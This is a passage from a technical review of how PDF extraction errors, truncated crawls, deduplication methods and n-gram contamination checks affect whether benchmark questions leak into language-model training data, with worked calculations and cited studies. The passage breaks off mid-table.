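The effect on the neighbouring words seems more serious, because a few damaged words can cause errors in undamaged ones elsewhere on the page. With shuffled words on the page, olmOCR 2's error rate on the undamaged words rose from 0.42% to 3.76%, while Tesseract's rose from 0.40% to 0.57%. However, these were artificial faults on otherwise clean pages, and a paper with ordinary typing errors has far fewer faults.

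Gardella and colleagues found that, on real scans, vision-language models corrected some of the original spelling mistakes and left others. The models replaced people's names and countries with different ones, often where the page was perfectly legible, and added names to lists. Several invented text for unreadable areas, despite an instruction to mark them as illegible. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found that such models sometimes got stuck repeating the same text when transcribing scans of Ancient Greek and Arabic editions, which traditional OCR did not do.

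Dataset builders can filter out the more obvious failures. Hugging Face dropped pages with repeated content from the RolmOCR output, and used another vision-language model to find nearly empty pages for which RolmOCR had invented text. A small substitution would be much harder to catch. If a model wrote that the tank leaks "six litres per minute", the sentence would still read normally, but the answer to the question would change. None of these studies measured how often such substitutions occur in modern research papers, though they are probably rare on clean pages, where error rates are low.

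### Files cut off by the crawler

Many PDFs are incomplete before extraction begins. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in training corpora, stores only the first part of any file above a size limit. In March 2025 it raised the limit from 1 MiB to 5 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte), and the share of PDFs that were cut off fell from 25.7% to 6.8%. FinePDFs draws on crawls up to February 2025, which all had the old limit.

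These shares understate the loss because the longest documents are the most likely to be cut. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which complete copies were also available. The old limit had cut 23% of the documents, but those documents held 63% of the text. The new limit would still have cut about 6% of the documents, which held 30% of the text.

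One might expect a file cut in half to yield the first half of the paper. Usually it yields nothing. A PDF normally ends with an index of where its parts are stored, and a cut removes the index. Foppiano cut the complete files at 1 MiB again and tried two common tools on the fragments. PDFium refused to open 96.7% of them and recovered 1.4% of their text. PyMuPDF can rebuild a missing index, so it opened 98.9%, but 72.4% of the fragments gave no text and it recovered only 11.4% overall. The share of the whole collection's text that is lost is then

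loss = E × (1 − r)

where E is the share of text in the cut files and r is the share of it that a tool recovers. For PyMuPDF this is 63.08% × (1 − 0.114), or about 56%, and for PDFium it is about 62%.

Downloading the files again helps if they are still online. Foppiano cites a success rate of 53.5% of files for FinePDFs. All these figures cover PDFs of every kind, not just research papers. A short paper with few images may well be under even the old limit, while one with many large figures and a long appendix is at greater risk. If a tool recovers part of such a paper, an appendix at the end is least likely to survive.

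### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is an extraction error that became famous because language models repeat it. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique, but the "vegetative" version is meaningless. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper, which the journal later retracted, and passed it on to Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers. Magazinov found a likely origin in two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them had apparently read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other.

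The phrase also has a second origin. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, report that it appeared in the English text of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. They attribute this to a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

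Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the 1950s papers to complete. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

This is good evidence that GPT-3's training data contained the phrase. It is weaker evidence about when the phrase entered training data, because GPT-2 was much smaller and could have failed to retain the phrase even if it was trained on it. Snoswell and colleagues name Common Crawl as the most likely source, but they inferred this by comparing what developers had disclosed about their training data, and do not report finding the passage in the data itself. The test also does not settle which copies the model learned from. The prompts came from the 1950s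 papers, which points towards the bad scans, but the Iranian papers contained the same three words and were also available before GPT-3 came out.

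## How well deduplication removes altered copies

Copies of the tank paper that reach a training corpus by different routes seldom match character for character. Whether deduplication removes the extra copies depends on what the method requires two texts to share, which may be the whole document, a long run of tokens, a paragraph, or a large proportion of short phrases.

### Four ways to find a copy

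The simplest deduplication method is to hash each whole document and discard any whose hash has already occurred. Changing one character gives a different hash, so an altered copy stays in the corpus.

Some developers hash only part of each document. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that the builders of RealNews, a corpus of news articles, hashed the first 100 characters. This method would match two copies of a paper that differ only on page five, but it would miss the match if a university repository had added a cover page to one of them.

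A second method removes long strings that occur more than once, wherever they are. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one sequence and built a suffix array, a list of every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Passages that start the same way end up next to each other, so a single pass through the list finds every repeat. When two documents share at least 50 consecutive tokens, the program cuts the shared passage from one of them. The researchers checked 25-token matches by hand and found no false ones, then doubled the minimum to 50 to be safe.

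One changed character splits a shared passage in two. This hardly matters in a copy of a whole paper, because the text on either side is usually still longer than 50 tokens. It matters more when a different paper quotes only the tank question, which is about 60 tokens long, because one damaged word anywhere except near its ends leaves no matching run of 50 tokens. If the quotation is intact, this method will find it, but methods that compare whole documents will miss it because the two papers share less than 1% of their text.

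A third method, used by C4's developers, is to hash each paragraph and remove the repeats. If one character differs, the filter misses that paragraph but still catches the other repeated ones. Differences in line breaks can hide much more of the repeated text. If one extraction tool starts a new line wherever the printed page did and another only at the end of a paragraph, a filter that splits text at line breaks will find almost no matches between the two copies.

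*LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) describes a more tolerant filter, which *DataComp-LM* (2024) used for its web corpus. The filter removes a paragraph if a large enough share of its n-grams has occurred before. A single changed character seldom changes that share much.

The fourth method, MinHash, is by far the most popular, according to Khan and colleagues, and it was still the standard in *PUFFER* (2026), a proposal for deduplicating corpora that keep growing. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, give a complete recipe, which they used on a corpus of web pages:

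1. List every run of five consecutive words in the document.
2. Apply 112 different hash functions to every run, and keep only the smallest result from each function.
3. Divide the 112 results into 14 bands of eight.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all eight results agree in at least one band.

The method works because, for any one hash function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, J. All eight results in a band therefore agree with probability J⁸, and the chance that at least one of the 14 bands agrees is

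chance of a match = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

FineWeb's MinHash deduplication has a 56% chance of matching two documents with a similarity of 0.7, rising to 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. One changed character affects at most five of the thousands of five-word runs in a paper, so it has practically no effect on whether a copy is matched.

### How much damage MinHash tolerates

Suppose a corpus contains a clean copy of a paper and a second copy in which text extraction has damaged a share p of the words at random. A five-word run survives only if all five words do, which has probability

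s = (1 − p)⁵

If each copy has N runs, the two copies share sN of them, and 2N − sN occur in either copy. The similarity is therefore

J = s / (2 − s)

The table below applies the matching formula to this similarity and includes the settings Lee and colleagues used, 450 bands of 20 hashes. The last column shows the share of the damaged copy's words that the 50-token rule would remove, taking 50 tokens as 38 English words. That share is (1 − p)³⁸ × (1 + 37p).

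| Second copy | Similarity | Caught with 14 bands of 8 | Caught with 450 bands of 20 | Words removed by 50-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of words damaged | 0.91 | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | 94% |
| 2% damaged | 0.82 | 97% | 99.99% | 81% |
| 3% damaged | 0.75 | 78% | 78% | 66% |
| 5% damaged | 0.63 | 30% | 4% | 41% |
| 10% damaged | 0.42 | 1% | Under 0.01% | 9% |
| Undamaged but cut to half its length | 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% | 100% |

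MinHash almost certainly catches a copy with 2% damage but probably misses one with 5%. It would catch nearly every copy at the error rates reported earlier for clean single pages, and miss most copies at the rates reported for microfilm. Modern papers with columns, tables and equations probably fall somewhere in between, but nobody seems to have measured the relevant figure, the share of five-word runs that two extractions of the same paper have in common.

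Using more hashes makes the method catch more pairs above the similarity threshold and fewer below it, so it does not help with badly damaged copies. Lee and colleagues also counted a candidate pair as duplicates only if its true Jaccard similarity and a similarity based on edit distance were both above 0.8. Under the assumptions above, a copy with more than about 2.3% of its words damaged fails the Jaccard check, even if the bands match.

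*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes another web corpus, reports splitting 9,000 hashes into 20 buckets of 450. This must be a mistake for 450 buckets of 20, because the printed arrangement would miss most pairs with a similarity of 0.99. Penedo and colleagues attribute the 450-bucket arrangement to the paper.

The calculation makes several assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

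- **Damage falls at random.** If the same 5% of damaged words formed one block, the 14-band version would catch the copy 99.98% of the time instead of 30%. If they were evenly spaced, as line numbers or line-end hyphens roughly are, it would catch 21%.
- **One copy is clean.** If each copy had its own 2% of damaged words, a run would have to survive both extractions, and the chance of a match would fall from 97% to 53%.
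- **The copies contain the same material.** Suppose one builder removed the reference list and this was 15% of the paper. The similarity would start at 0.85, and 2% damage to the other copy would reduce the chance of a match to about 61%.
- **Nearly every run occurs only once in the paper.** This is close to true for five-word runs in ordinary prose, though less so in tables of results.

Deduplication can work better when a paper has several copies than when it has only two. Penedo and colleagues put two documents in the same group if both match a third, even if they do not match each other, and then keep one document from the group at random. A damaged copy can therefore be removed because it matches a less damaged one, but the random choice can also keep the damaged copy and remove the others.

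The length of the n-gram matters as much as the bands. *K2-V2* specifies 13-grams and 128 hashes, but not whether a 13-gram is 13 words or 13 characters. At a threshold of 0.8, standard software divides 128 hashes into nine bands, as Khan and colleagues note. With 13 hashes in each band, 13-word runs would give only a 31% chance of catching a copy with 1% damage, and about 2% at 2% damage. Runs of 13 characters cover only about three words each, and would give a chance of over 99% at 1% damage. The K2 Team also converted the text to lower case and stripped punctuation and extra spaces before comparing it. This removes some formatting differences, but it doesn't restore lost ligatures or remove stray line numbers.

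In the last column of the table, the 50-token rule still removes 41% of a copy that MinHash would probably miss, but it leaves the text around the damage. In a real paper the damage is concentrated in tables and equations, so a benchmark question in an appendix table is more likely to remain than a paragraph of the introduction.

### A test on scientific papers

Only one of the studies discussed here, by Khan and colleagues, tested these methods directly on papers. They started from the *AdaParse* collection, in which each article has one version from a web page and one that PyMuPDF, Nougat or Tesseract extracted from the PDF. Half the duplicates they made were different extractions of the same paper, and half were versions cut off at a random point. They chose the best settings for each method on 24,000 documents, then tested the methods on sets of 50,000 documents containing 10% to 90%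 duplicates.

MinHash found between 70% and 90% of the duplicates with very permissive settings. It worked best when comparing single words with a similarity threshold of 0.5, and its results got worse at higher thresholds. Exact paragraph matching, as used for the Dolma corpus, found fewer than 40%. The more tolerant n-gram filters found the most duplicates, but they also removed more documents that were not duplicates, especially when real duplicates were rare.

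Single words probably worked best because a damaged word affects only itself, instead of five overlapping runs of words, and because the first half of a paper already contains well over half of its different words. But two different papers on the same topic can also share half their vocabulary. Such pairs may be uncommon in a test set of 50,000 documents from many disciplines, but a corpus of millions of papers would have far more of them. The 70–90% range is therefore probably better than developers achieve with ordinary settings. Khan and colleagues do not give separate results for the two kinds of duplicate, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from extraction and how much from the cuts.

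*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compared methods on noisy scans of news articles. It found that n-gram methods missed copies when scanning errors left too few n-grams in common, and that neural methods did better. Because even two scans of the same page can give different text, *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning up scanned books, used SimHash, which gives similar documents similar codes. It computed a 128-bit code for each text from its 9-grams. This method tolerates some noise, but it compares whole texts, so it would not find a short quotation.

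### What removing duplicates does to memorisation

Most of the evidence that deduplication reduces memorisation goes back to Lee and colleagues, who studied four English datasets. Two of them, C4 and RealNews, had already been through the simple filters described above. The researchers ran MinHash and the 50-token rule on all four, and also looked for overlap with the validation sets, the texts developers hold back from training to test a model.

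| Dataset | Training documents that were near-copies | Training tokens in repeated 50-token strings | Validation documents with a near-copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B (single sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

One 61-word passage about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times in C4's training data and 61 times in its validation set. The figure for repeated strings in LM1B is low because about 90% of its documents are shorter than 50 tokens, and the rule can't match documents that short even when they are identical. The rule would also miss a short benchmark question that stands alone as a document.

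Transformer-XL, a model trained on LM1B, predicted validation sentences much better when the training data contained near-copies of them. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 10.1 on those sentences and 23.6 on sentences without near-copies.

Lee and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4, a version without near-copies, and a version without repeated strings. They had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token string copied exactly from the training data.

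| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-copies removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

This is the source of the common claim that deduplication cuts memorised output tenfold. After two passes, however, the reduction was only sixfold for the model trained without near-copies. The measure also favours the methods because it counts exact strings of 50 tokens, which one of the methods removes. A model that reproduced a passage with one word changed in every 30 would score zero. Both methods also leave one copy of each duplicated passage, which was enough to raise accuracy in some of the *Hubble* experiments.

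Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested whether the same three models could complete passages from the original C4, counting a passage only if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, the model trained on that data completed 3.6%, and the model trained without repeated strings completed 1.2%. Deduplication helped with passages repeated up to about 100 times but made no difference beyond that. The models completed passages with at least 408 repeats significantly more often than passages with fewer repeats.

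Carlini and colleagues suggest that any method fast enough for such large datasets will miss some duplicates. This seems plausible, particularly for the model trained without repeated strings, since altered copies were an obvious source of these passages once the exact repeats had gone. However, they did not search the deduplicated data for altered copies, and the model may instead have completed some passages without having memorised them, because some heavily repeated text is regular enough to predict. When Carlini and colleagues examined an odd result in a different family of models trained on C4, they found that many of the passages with around 140 repeats were mostly blank space.

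Few research papers have 100 copies in a corpus, so most fall in the range where deduplication reduced memorisation about threefold. That figure comes from web pages, whose near-copies are often templates with a few names or dates changed. When text extraction has damaged a paper's copies, they are harder to match, so deduplication may well help less.

### What current corpora do

Developers of open corpora now generally combine exact and fuzzy deduplication, but they differ in which documents they compare with each other:

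| Corpus | Exact duplicates | Fuzzy duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (2024) | No separate step | MinHash within each of 96 web crawls |
| FinePDFs (2025) | Yes | MinHash across all crawls, one language at a time, PDFs only |
| *Olmo 3* web pages (2025) | Across all the pages | MinHash within 32 parts, then repeated strings of 500 bytes within 56 parts |
| *K2-V2* (2025) | Yes | MinHash across 99 crawls and the curated sources, including papers |
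| *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) | Not described | MinHash within each collection |

The K2 approach is the only one in the table that compares a paper's LaTeX version with copies of it on the web. Its exact deduplication step reduced 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion before MinHash began.

Hugging Face compared the PDFs in FinePDFs only with other PDFs, using more hashes than for web pages because PDFs tend to be longer. It recommends that developers mix the result with web text, keeping PDFs below a quarter of the total. Unless developers check the PDFs against the web text, a paper can enter the mixture once as a PDF and again as a web page. Hugging Face records how many duplicates it found for each document, which helps auditors, but the count leaves out copies that its search missed.

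For the web pages in *Olmo 3*, exact deduplication removed 66% of the documents and MinHash removed 24% of the rest. *Olmo 3* divided the pages into 32 parts for MinHash and did not compare pages in different parts. If the division was random, two altered copies of a paper had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part. Of a hundred copies, about 31 would remain. Running MinHash within parts therefore works much better on mass-produced pages than on a paper with two or three copies. The final step removes repeated strings of at least 500 bytes. The tank question has about 320 characters, so it could remain in two otherwise different papers that both quote it exactly.

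*DataComp-LM* gives some idea of how many duplicates this kind of division leaves behind. Its developers ran MinHash over whole datasets that had already been deduplicated. This would have removed another 45% of the documents from their reconstruction of RefinedWeb, which they had deduplicated in 16 parts, and another 85% from their main corpus, which they had cleaned with the n-gram filter. They conclude that the filter and MinHash differ in what counts as a duplicate. These documents were web pages, and the rate for research papers could be much lower.

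### Why developers keep some duplicates

Part of the reason is the storage and computing time that deduplication requires. Khan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary MinHash index for five billion documents would need 277 terabytes and take 200 days to build without parallel processing. Their own version needs about 15 days and far less storage. The RefinedWeb team divided its data into 100 parts because it lacked the resources to process it all together.

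Lower similarity thresholds also remove more text that is not duplicated, so Tokpanov and colleagues had to accept some false matches at 40%. Lee and colleagues point out that removing repeated strings could delete the attribution from a quotation and leave the quotation. In the tank paper's appendix, it could delete the question and leave the answer.

In an influential paper, Penedo and colleagues argue that removing more duplicates can make a model worse. They first ran MinHash across all 96 crawls, working from newest to oldest and comparing each crawl with those already processed. This left 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. A model trained on a sample of the result was barely better than one trained without deduplication. They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting model did as well as one trained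 on RefinedWeb.

To find out why, Penedo and colleagues looked at a crawl from 2013. They trained one model on the 10% of its text that the first procedure had kept, and another on the 90% it had removed, after deduplicating that 90% separately. The second model did better. The kept text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting than the removed text. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing huge clusters of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

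This is good evidence about that procedure but weaker evidence that duplicates themselves are valuable. A page from 2013 survived only if no later crawl contained a similar one, so the procedure selected pages that had disappeared from the web, many of which were probably bad to begin with. The evaluation also used the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.7 billion parameters and did not measure memorisation. FineWeb can contain the same web page up to 96 times, once for each crawl, even if its text never changed, which matters considerably for an auditor.

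The K2 Team repeated documents that had many copies before deduplication, because it believed that pages which stay online for years tend to be good. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, offers a similar option by giving each surviving document a weight based on the number of copies found. It caps the weight for very large clusters, which are usually spam or standard text.

This repetition is in addition to any damaged copies that MinHash missed. If a paper that prints the tank question has ten copies and MinHash groups eight of them, one of the eight remains after deduplication. A model may then train several times on that copy and also on the two that MinHash missed.

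## How n-gram contamination checks work and which damage defeats them

Copies of a benchmark question that get past deduplication may still go through a contamination check, which compares the training text with the benchmark. Developers run these checks before training to delete matching passages, and after training to mark the test items that had a match and compare the model's scores with and without those items.

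Most checks follow the same steps. A program first normalises the benchmark and the training text by removing differences that should not count, such as capitals and punctuation. It then cuts each benchmark item into overlapping n-grams, looks for them in the training text, and applies a rule for how much has to match. Two checks that both use 13-grams can give opposite results on a damaged copy, because one requires a single match and the other requires most of the question to match.

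### The rules up to 2024

Later developers mostly copied or adapted the rules in four reports. OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Meta published *Llama 2* (2023), which also states the rule Google had used for its PaLM model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | What the check looks for | When a test item counts as contaminated |
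|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Runs of 8 to 13 words, ignoring capitals and punctuation | One run matches |
| PaLM | 8-grams | At least 70% of them match |
| GPT-4 | Three random strings of 50 characters, after deleting spaces and symbols | One string matches |
| Llama 2 | Runs of more than 10 tokens, with up to four mismatches | "Clean" if under 20% of its tokens are in a match, "dirty" at 80% or more |
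| Llama 3 | 8-grams | The share of its tokens in a match reaches a cut-off chosen for each benchmark |

For GPT-3, OpenAI ran one search before training and another afterwards. In the first, it looked for any 13-gram from a benchmark and cut it out along with a 200-character window around it. It discarded leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and removed the whole document if the cuts left more than ten pieces. A paper with a dozen sample questions scattered through it would be removed entirely, while a paper with one would lose only the question and its surroundings. OpenAI had at first removed every document with a match, but this deleted too many books because of a single quoted line. The filter also had a bug that made it fail on long documents, and OpenAI found the bug too late to retrain the model.

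OpenAI's filter ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than ten training documents, because most of those OpenAI inspected were common phrases or legal boilerplate. If duplicated papers put eleven intact copies of a benchmark question in the corpus, the filter would leave all eleven in place. Extraction damage could help, because if two of the copies were damaged, some of the question's 13-grams would occur in only nine documents, and the filter would cut them out.

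For the second search, OpenAI set the length of the run separately for each benchmark. It used the 5th percentile of the items' word counts, but never less than 8 words or more than 13. For a benchmark of questions like the tank problem, the run is 13 words long.

The GPT-4 check, which searches for 50-character strings, is simpler and takes less compute. It usually ignores the answer and sometimes the multiple-choice options. According to the report, a small difference between the two texts can make the check miss a match. Xu and colleagues also search for 50-character strings, but they test one starting at every word and apply Llama 2's cut-offs of 20% and 80% to the share they find.

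Llama 2's rule was the first of these to tolerate small differences. A match has to begin with ten identical tokens and end on an identical one, but may differ in up to four positions in between. Meta compared tokens instead of words, and formatted each item as it would appear to the model in the test. It also repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths of up to 50 tokens. With a short minimum, an item can look contaminated because its phrases occur separately in many unrelated documents, even though they never appear together in the training data.

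### What developers used in 2026

These rules are several years old, but the oldest is still common. *Tmax* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, flags a training task if it shares one run of 13 tokens with a benchmark task. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks, flags any document with one matching 13-gram, counting each Chinese character as half a word. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used a 13-gram index to check four web corpora against 12 benchmarks.

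*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to biomedical research articles and abstracts. It drops any paper that shares a 13-gram with the question, context or answer of a test item. In PubMedQA, one of the benchmarks, the question comes from an article's title and the context from its abstract. If the full texts still have their reference lists, the filter could also drop papers that merely cite a test article with a long title.

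Other developers use a short n-gram to find candidates and then check those candidates more closely. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a set of medical models, one shared 8-gram makes a training sample a candidate. A second step aligns the two token sequences, which removes accidental matches but keeps lightly reworded ones.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the K2 Team's newer models, and *FLUX* (2026), which describes a web corpus, both use the Olmo team's tool. The K2 Team raised the length of the first match from 5 tokens to 8. The tool then scores the overlap around each match. It gives rare n-grams more weight and requires a closer match for short items. The K2 Team removes documents that score at least 0.85. A document that contains only the question scores lower than one that also contains the answer, so a table may be harder to catch if extraction leaves its answers far from its questions.

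*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check on data for the later stages of training that combines 8-grams and 13-grams with a search for similar meaning. If half of the benchmark question's n-grams match or the meanings are close enough, the check passes the pair to a language model for a verdict. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), on a model that writes formal proofs, describes a stricter rule for problems in ordinary language. It automatically removes only matches of the complete statement and leaves approximate ones for people to review, so a single damaged word that normalisation can't repair prevents an automatic match.

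### How much damage a question can take

Suppose text extraction damages each word of a 60-word question with probability p, independently of the others. As in the MinHash calculation, the expected share of n-grams that remain intact is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance that at least one remains intact is much higher, because there are 48 13-grams and the damage would have to break them all. Let R(w) be the chance that the first w words contain an intact run of n. It is zero when w is less than n, and R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ. For longer texts,

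R(w) = R(w − 1) + p(1 − p)ⁿ × [1 − R(w − n − 1)]

The second term is the chance that the first intact run ends at word w. This requires n undamaged words in a row, a damaged word just before them, and no earlier intact run.

| Words damaged | At least one 13-gram intact | Share of 13-grams intact | At least one 8-gram intact | Share of 8-grams intact | Share of words in an intact 8-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
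| 5% | 99.5% | 51% | Over 99.99% | 66% | 86% |
| 10% | 92% | 25% | 99.9% | 43% | 69% |
| 20% | 49% | 5.5% | 94% | 17% | 37% |

The tank question itself has 55 words, not 60 as stated earlier. The correction lowers the chances in the table by at most four percentage points.

At 5% damage, GPT-3's rule almost never misses the question. PaLM's rule requires 70% of the 8-grams to match, so it would catch only 37% of damaged copies. A rule that required 80% of the 13-grams would catch about 11%. GPT-4's rule falls in between. Each 50-character string, with spaces removed, covers about 11 words of the tank question and has roughly a 57% chance of being intact. Three independent strings would catch the copy 92% of the time, but strings from so short a question usually overlap, so the true figure is a little lower.

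If a rule needs only one matching n-gram, evenly spaced damage can defeat it with far fewer wrong words than clustered damage. Breaking every n-gram in a text of W words takes at least W/n damaged words, rounded down, so four evenly spaced errors are enough for 60 words and 13-grams. If the damage is all at one end, 47 of the 60 words can be wrong and one 13-gram will still match.

Real faults have their own patterns. The next table shows how many of the tank question's n-grams remain intact after some of the faults described earlier, before any normalisation.

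| Fault | Intact 13-grams, of 43 | Intact 8-grams, of 48 | Words in an intact 8-gram, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running header after "How many minutes" | 32 | 41 | 55 |
| "Tauk" for "tank" and 284 for 234 | 28 | 38 | 52 |
| File cut off after "The tank holds" | 27 | 32 | 39 |
| "Fi" lost from four words | 13 | 23 | 37 |
| Line number after every ten words | 0 | 15 | 50 |
| Another column's text after every seven words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

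The line numbers leave the question's words unchanged but break every 13-gram, so a check like GPT-3's would find no match. PaLM's check would match 31% of the 8-grams and pass the question as clean. If Llama 3's check counted words instead of tokens, it would find 91% of the words inside matching 8-grams and flag the question at almost any cut-off. GPT-4's check would catch the question about one time in eight, because only 9 of the 214 possible strings avoid a line number.

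Llama 2's tolerance for mismatches does not help with line numbers, because an extra number shifts every later word by one place and the words no longer line up with the original. The ten words between two numbers could still match by themselves, but ten words of simple English make perhaps ten to thirteen tokens, which is close to the minimum length for a match, so the result would depend on the tokeniser.

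GPT-3's rule easily catches the copy with lost letters, even though that copy is unsolvable, but misses the copy with line numbers, which is still perfectly solvable. Whether a check finds a copy therefore depends less on the amount of damage than on the spacing of the damage and the matching rule.

These calculations assume that the benchmark's text is clean and that the paper quotes it exactly. They are not measurements, and none of the reports above tests its rule on text extracted from papers.

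### What normalisation can repair

Lower-casing and removing punctuation fix the most trivial differences but do less for words split at the end of a line. GPT-3's rule separates words at spaces, so "con- stant" becomes "con" and "stant", and neither matches "constant". GPT-4's rule deletes spaces and symbols, which restores "constant" and repairs words that have run together. But it keeps digits, so line numbers still break the match.

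*TinyGSM* (2023), which describes a synthetic set of school mathematics problems, removed numbers as well as punctuation before looking for 13-grams. Its developers were not working with PDFs, but this method would restore all 43 of the tank question's 13-grams that line numbers had broken, although the few that contain the tank's capacity of 234 litres would match without that number. However, two problems with the same wording but different numbers would also look identical. In a benchmark of mathematics questions, such a match could be a false positive or a useful warning, depending on what the auditor wants to find.

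Ligatures can be repaired if the extracted text still contains the special character. The Unicode standard NFKC replaces the single character for "fi" with the two ordinary letters. Kim and colleagues use it to prepare text for a word-frequency measure, and *daVinci-Prover* also normalises Unicode before comparing problems. If the extraction program dropped the character, normalisation cannot restore "ve" to "five". A dictionary-based correction might, but it might equally change a correct technical term.

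*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on a translated training corpus, describes applying the same normalisation to the benchmark and the training text. This is necessary, but it only removes differences that the procedure was designed to ignore. It doesn't reorder interleaved columns or remove a running header, since both consist of ordinary words, and it doesn't restore a missing equation or table cell. *daVinci-Prover* normalises mathematical notation too, which should help when the same formula is written differently in two copies, provided that neither copy has lost it.

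The order of the steps can also matter. *FLUX* runs its check on the raw documents, before parsing and filtering. A later step that removes line numbers or page headers could rejoin a question that was in pieces when the check ran. Checking again after cleaning would catch the rejoined question, but would require a second pass over the corpus.

Normalisation sometimes seems to make matching worse. In a comparison of contamination rules described at the end of this section, the two rules without normalisation did better than the two with it for one set of models on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA. The researchers suspected that normalisation was the cause, but the rules also differed in other ways.

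### Why short n-grams bring false positives

The last two tables support using 8-grams rather than 13-grams. Shorter runs would tolerate even more damage, but they also occur by chance more often. The five-word run "How many minutes after the" could come from thousands of pages unrelated to a leaking tank.

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) shows how fast this effect grows, using a benchmark of CNN news articles. A search for shared 9-grams flagged 3.48% of training documents, compared with 1.32% for 10-grams and 0.54% for 11-grams. Each extra word therefore removed about 60% of the flagged documents, some of which may well have been partial copies rather than false positives.

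GPT-3's eight-word minimum was meant to reduce accidental matches. Meta still had this problem with Llama 3 at that length. On the knowledge test MMLU and the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, 8-gram matching marked so many items as contaminated that too few clean ones remained for a useful comparison.

Long runs can also match without copying, especially in computer code, where programmers write the same short routines again and again. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a collection of industrial source code, removed 907 files that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark solution. One generic way of dividing a list accounted for 380 of them. The developers concluded that most of the files were not copies of solutions but removed them anyway, preferring to delete too much rather than too little.

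A match can also be genuine and still give the model no advantage. GPT-3's check marked 94% of the items in DROP, a reading test, as contaminated. OpenAI found that every matching document contained the passage that the test gives the model to read, but none of the questions or answers.

The two-stage checks in the 2026 reports are meant to combine the benefits of short and long n-grams. A short n-gram finds more of the damaged copies, and the second stage throws out accidental matches. But the second stage can also reject damaged copies. *K2-Horizon* would probably find an 8-token match in a tank question with 5% of its words damaged, but the overlap could score below the 0.85 cut-off. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches that the K2 Team removed scored 0.95 or higher, so either damaged copies are rare in its data or the cut-off leaves many of them in.

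### Judging a rule by its effect on scores

Most developers chose the length of their n-grams by convention. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, tried to choose it from evidence. Their method, called ConTAM, assumes that a good rule picks out the items on which a model has an unfair advantage. It measures this by the estimated performance gain:

gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items marked clean

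To see whether the gain could be noise, they divide it by its standard error:

z = gain / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of scores on the whole benchmark and N is the number of clean items. Suppose a model gets 60% of 1,000 questions right, but only 54% of the 700 that a rule marks as clean. The gain is 6 percentage points, σ is 0.49, and z is about 3.2, which is unlikely to be chance.

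The researchers compared four ways of scoring an item. N-gram match takes the share of its n-grams that occur in the training data, as PaLM's rule does. Token match takes the share of its tokens that are in a matching n-gram. Token extend does the same but lets matches continue past a few mismatches, as Llama 2's rule does. Longest match, which was new, counts only the tokens in the single longest match, so scattered phrases from different documents can't add up to a high score.

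They applied these rules to 13 benchmarks and seven models, with n set to 8, 10, 13 or 20. Four of the models were from Meta's first Llama series, and the other three were Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. For each model-benchmark pair, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest z.

| Rule | Model and benchmark pairs with a significant gain, of 91 |
|---|---|
| N-gram match | 37 |
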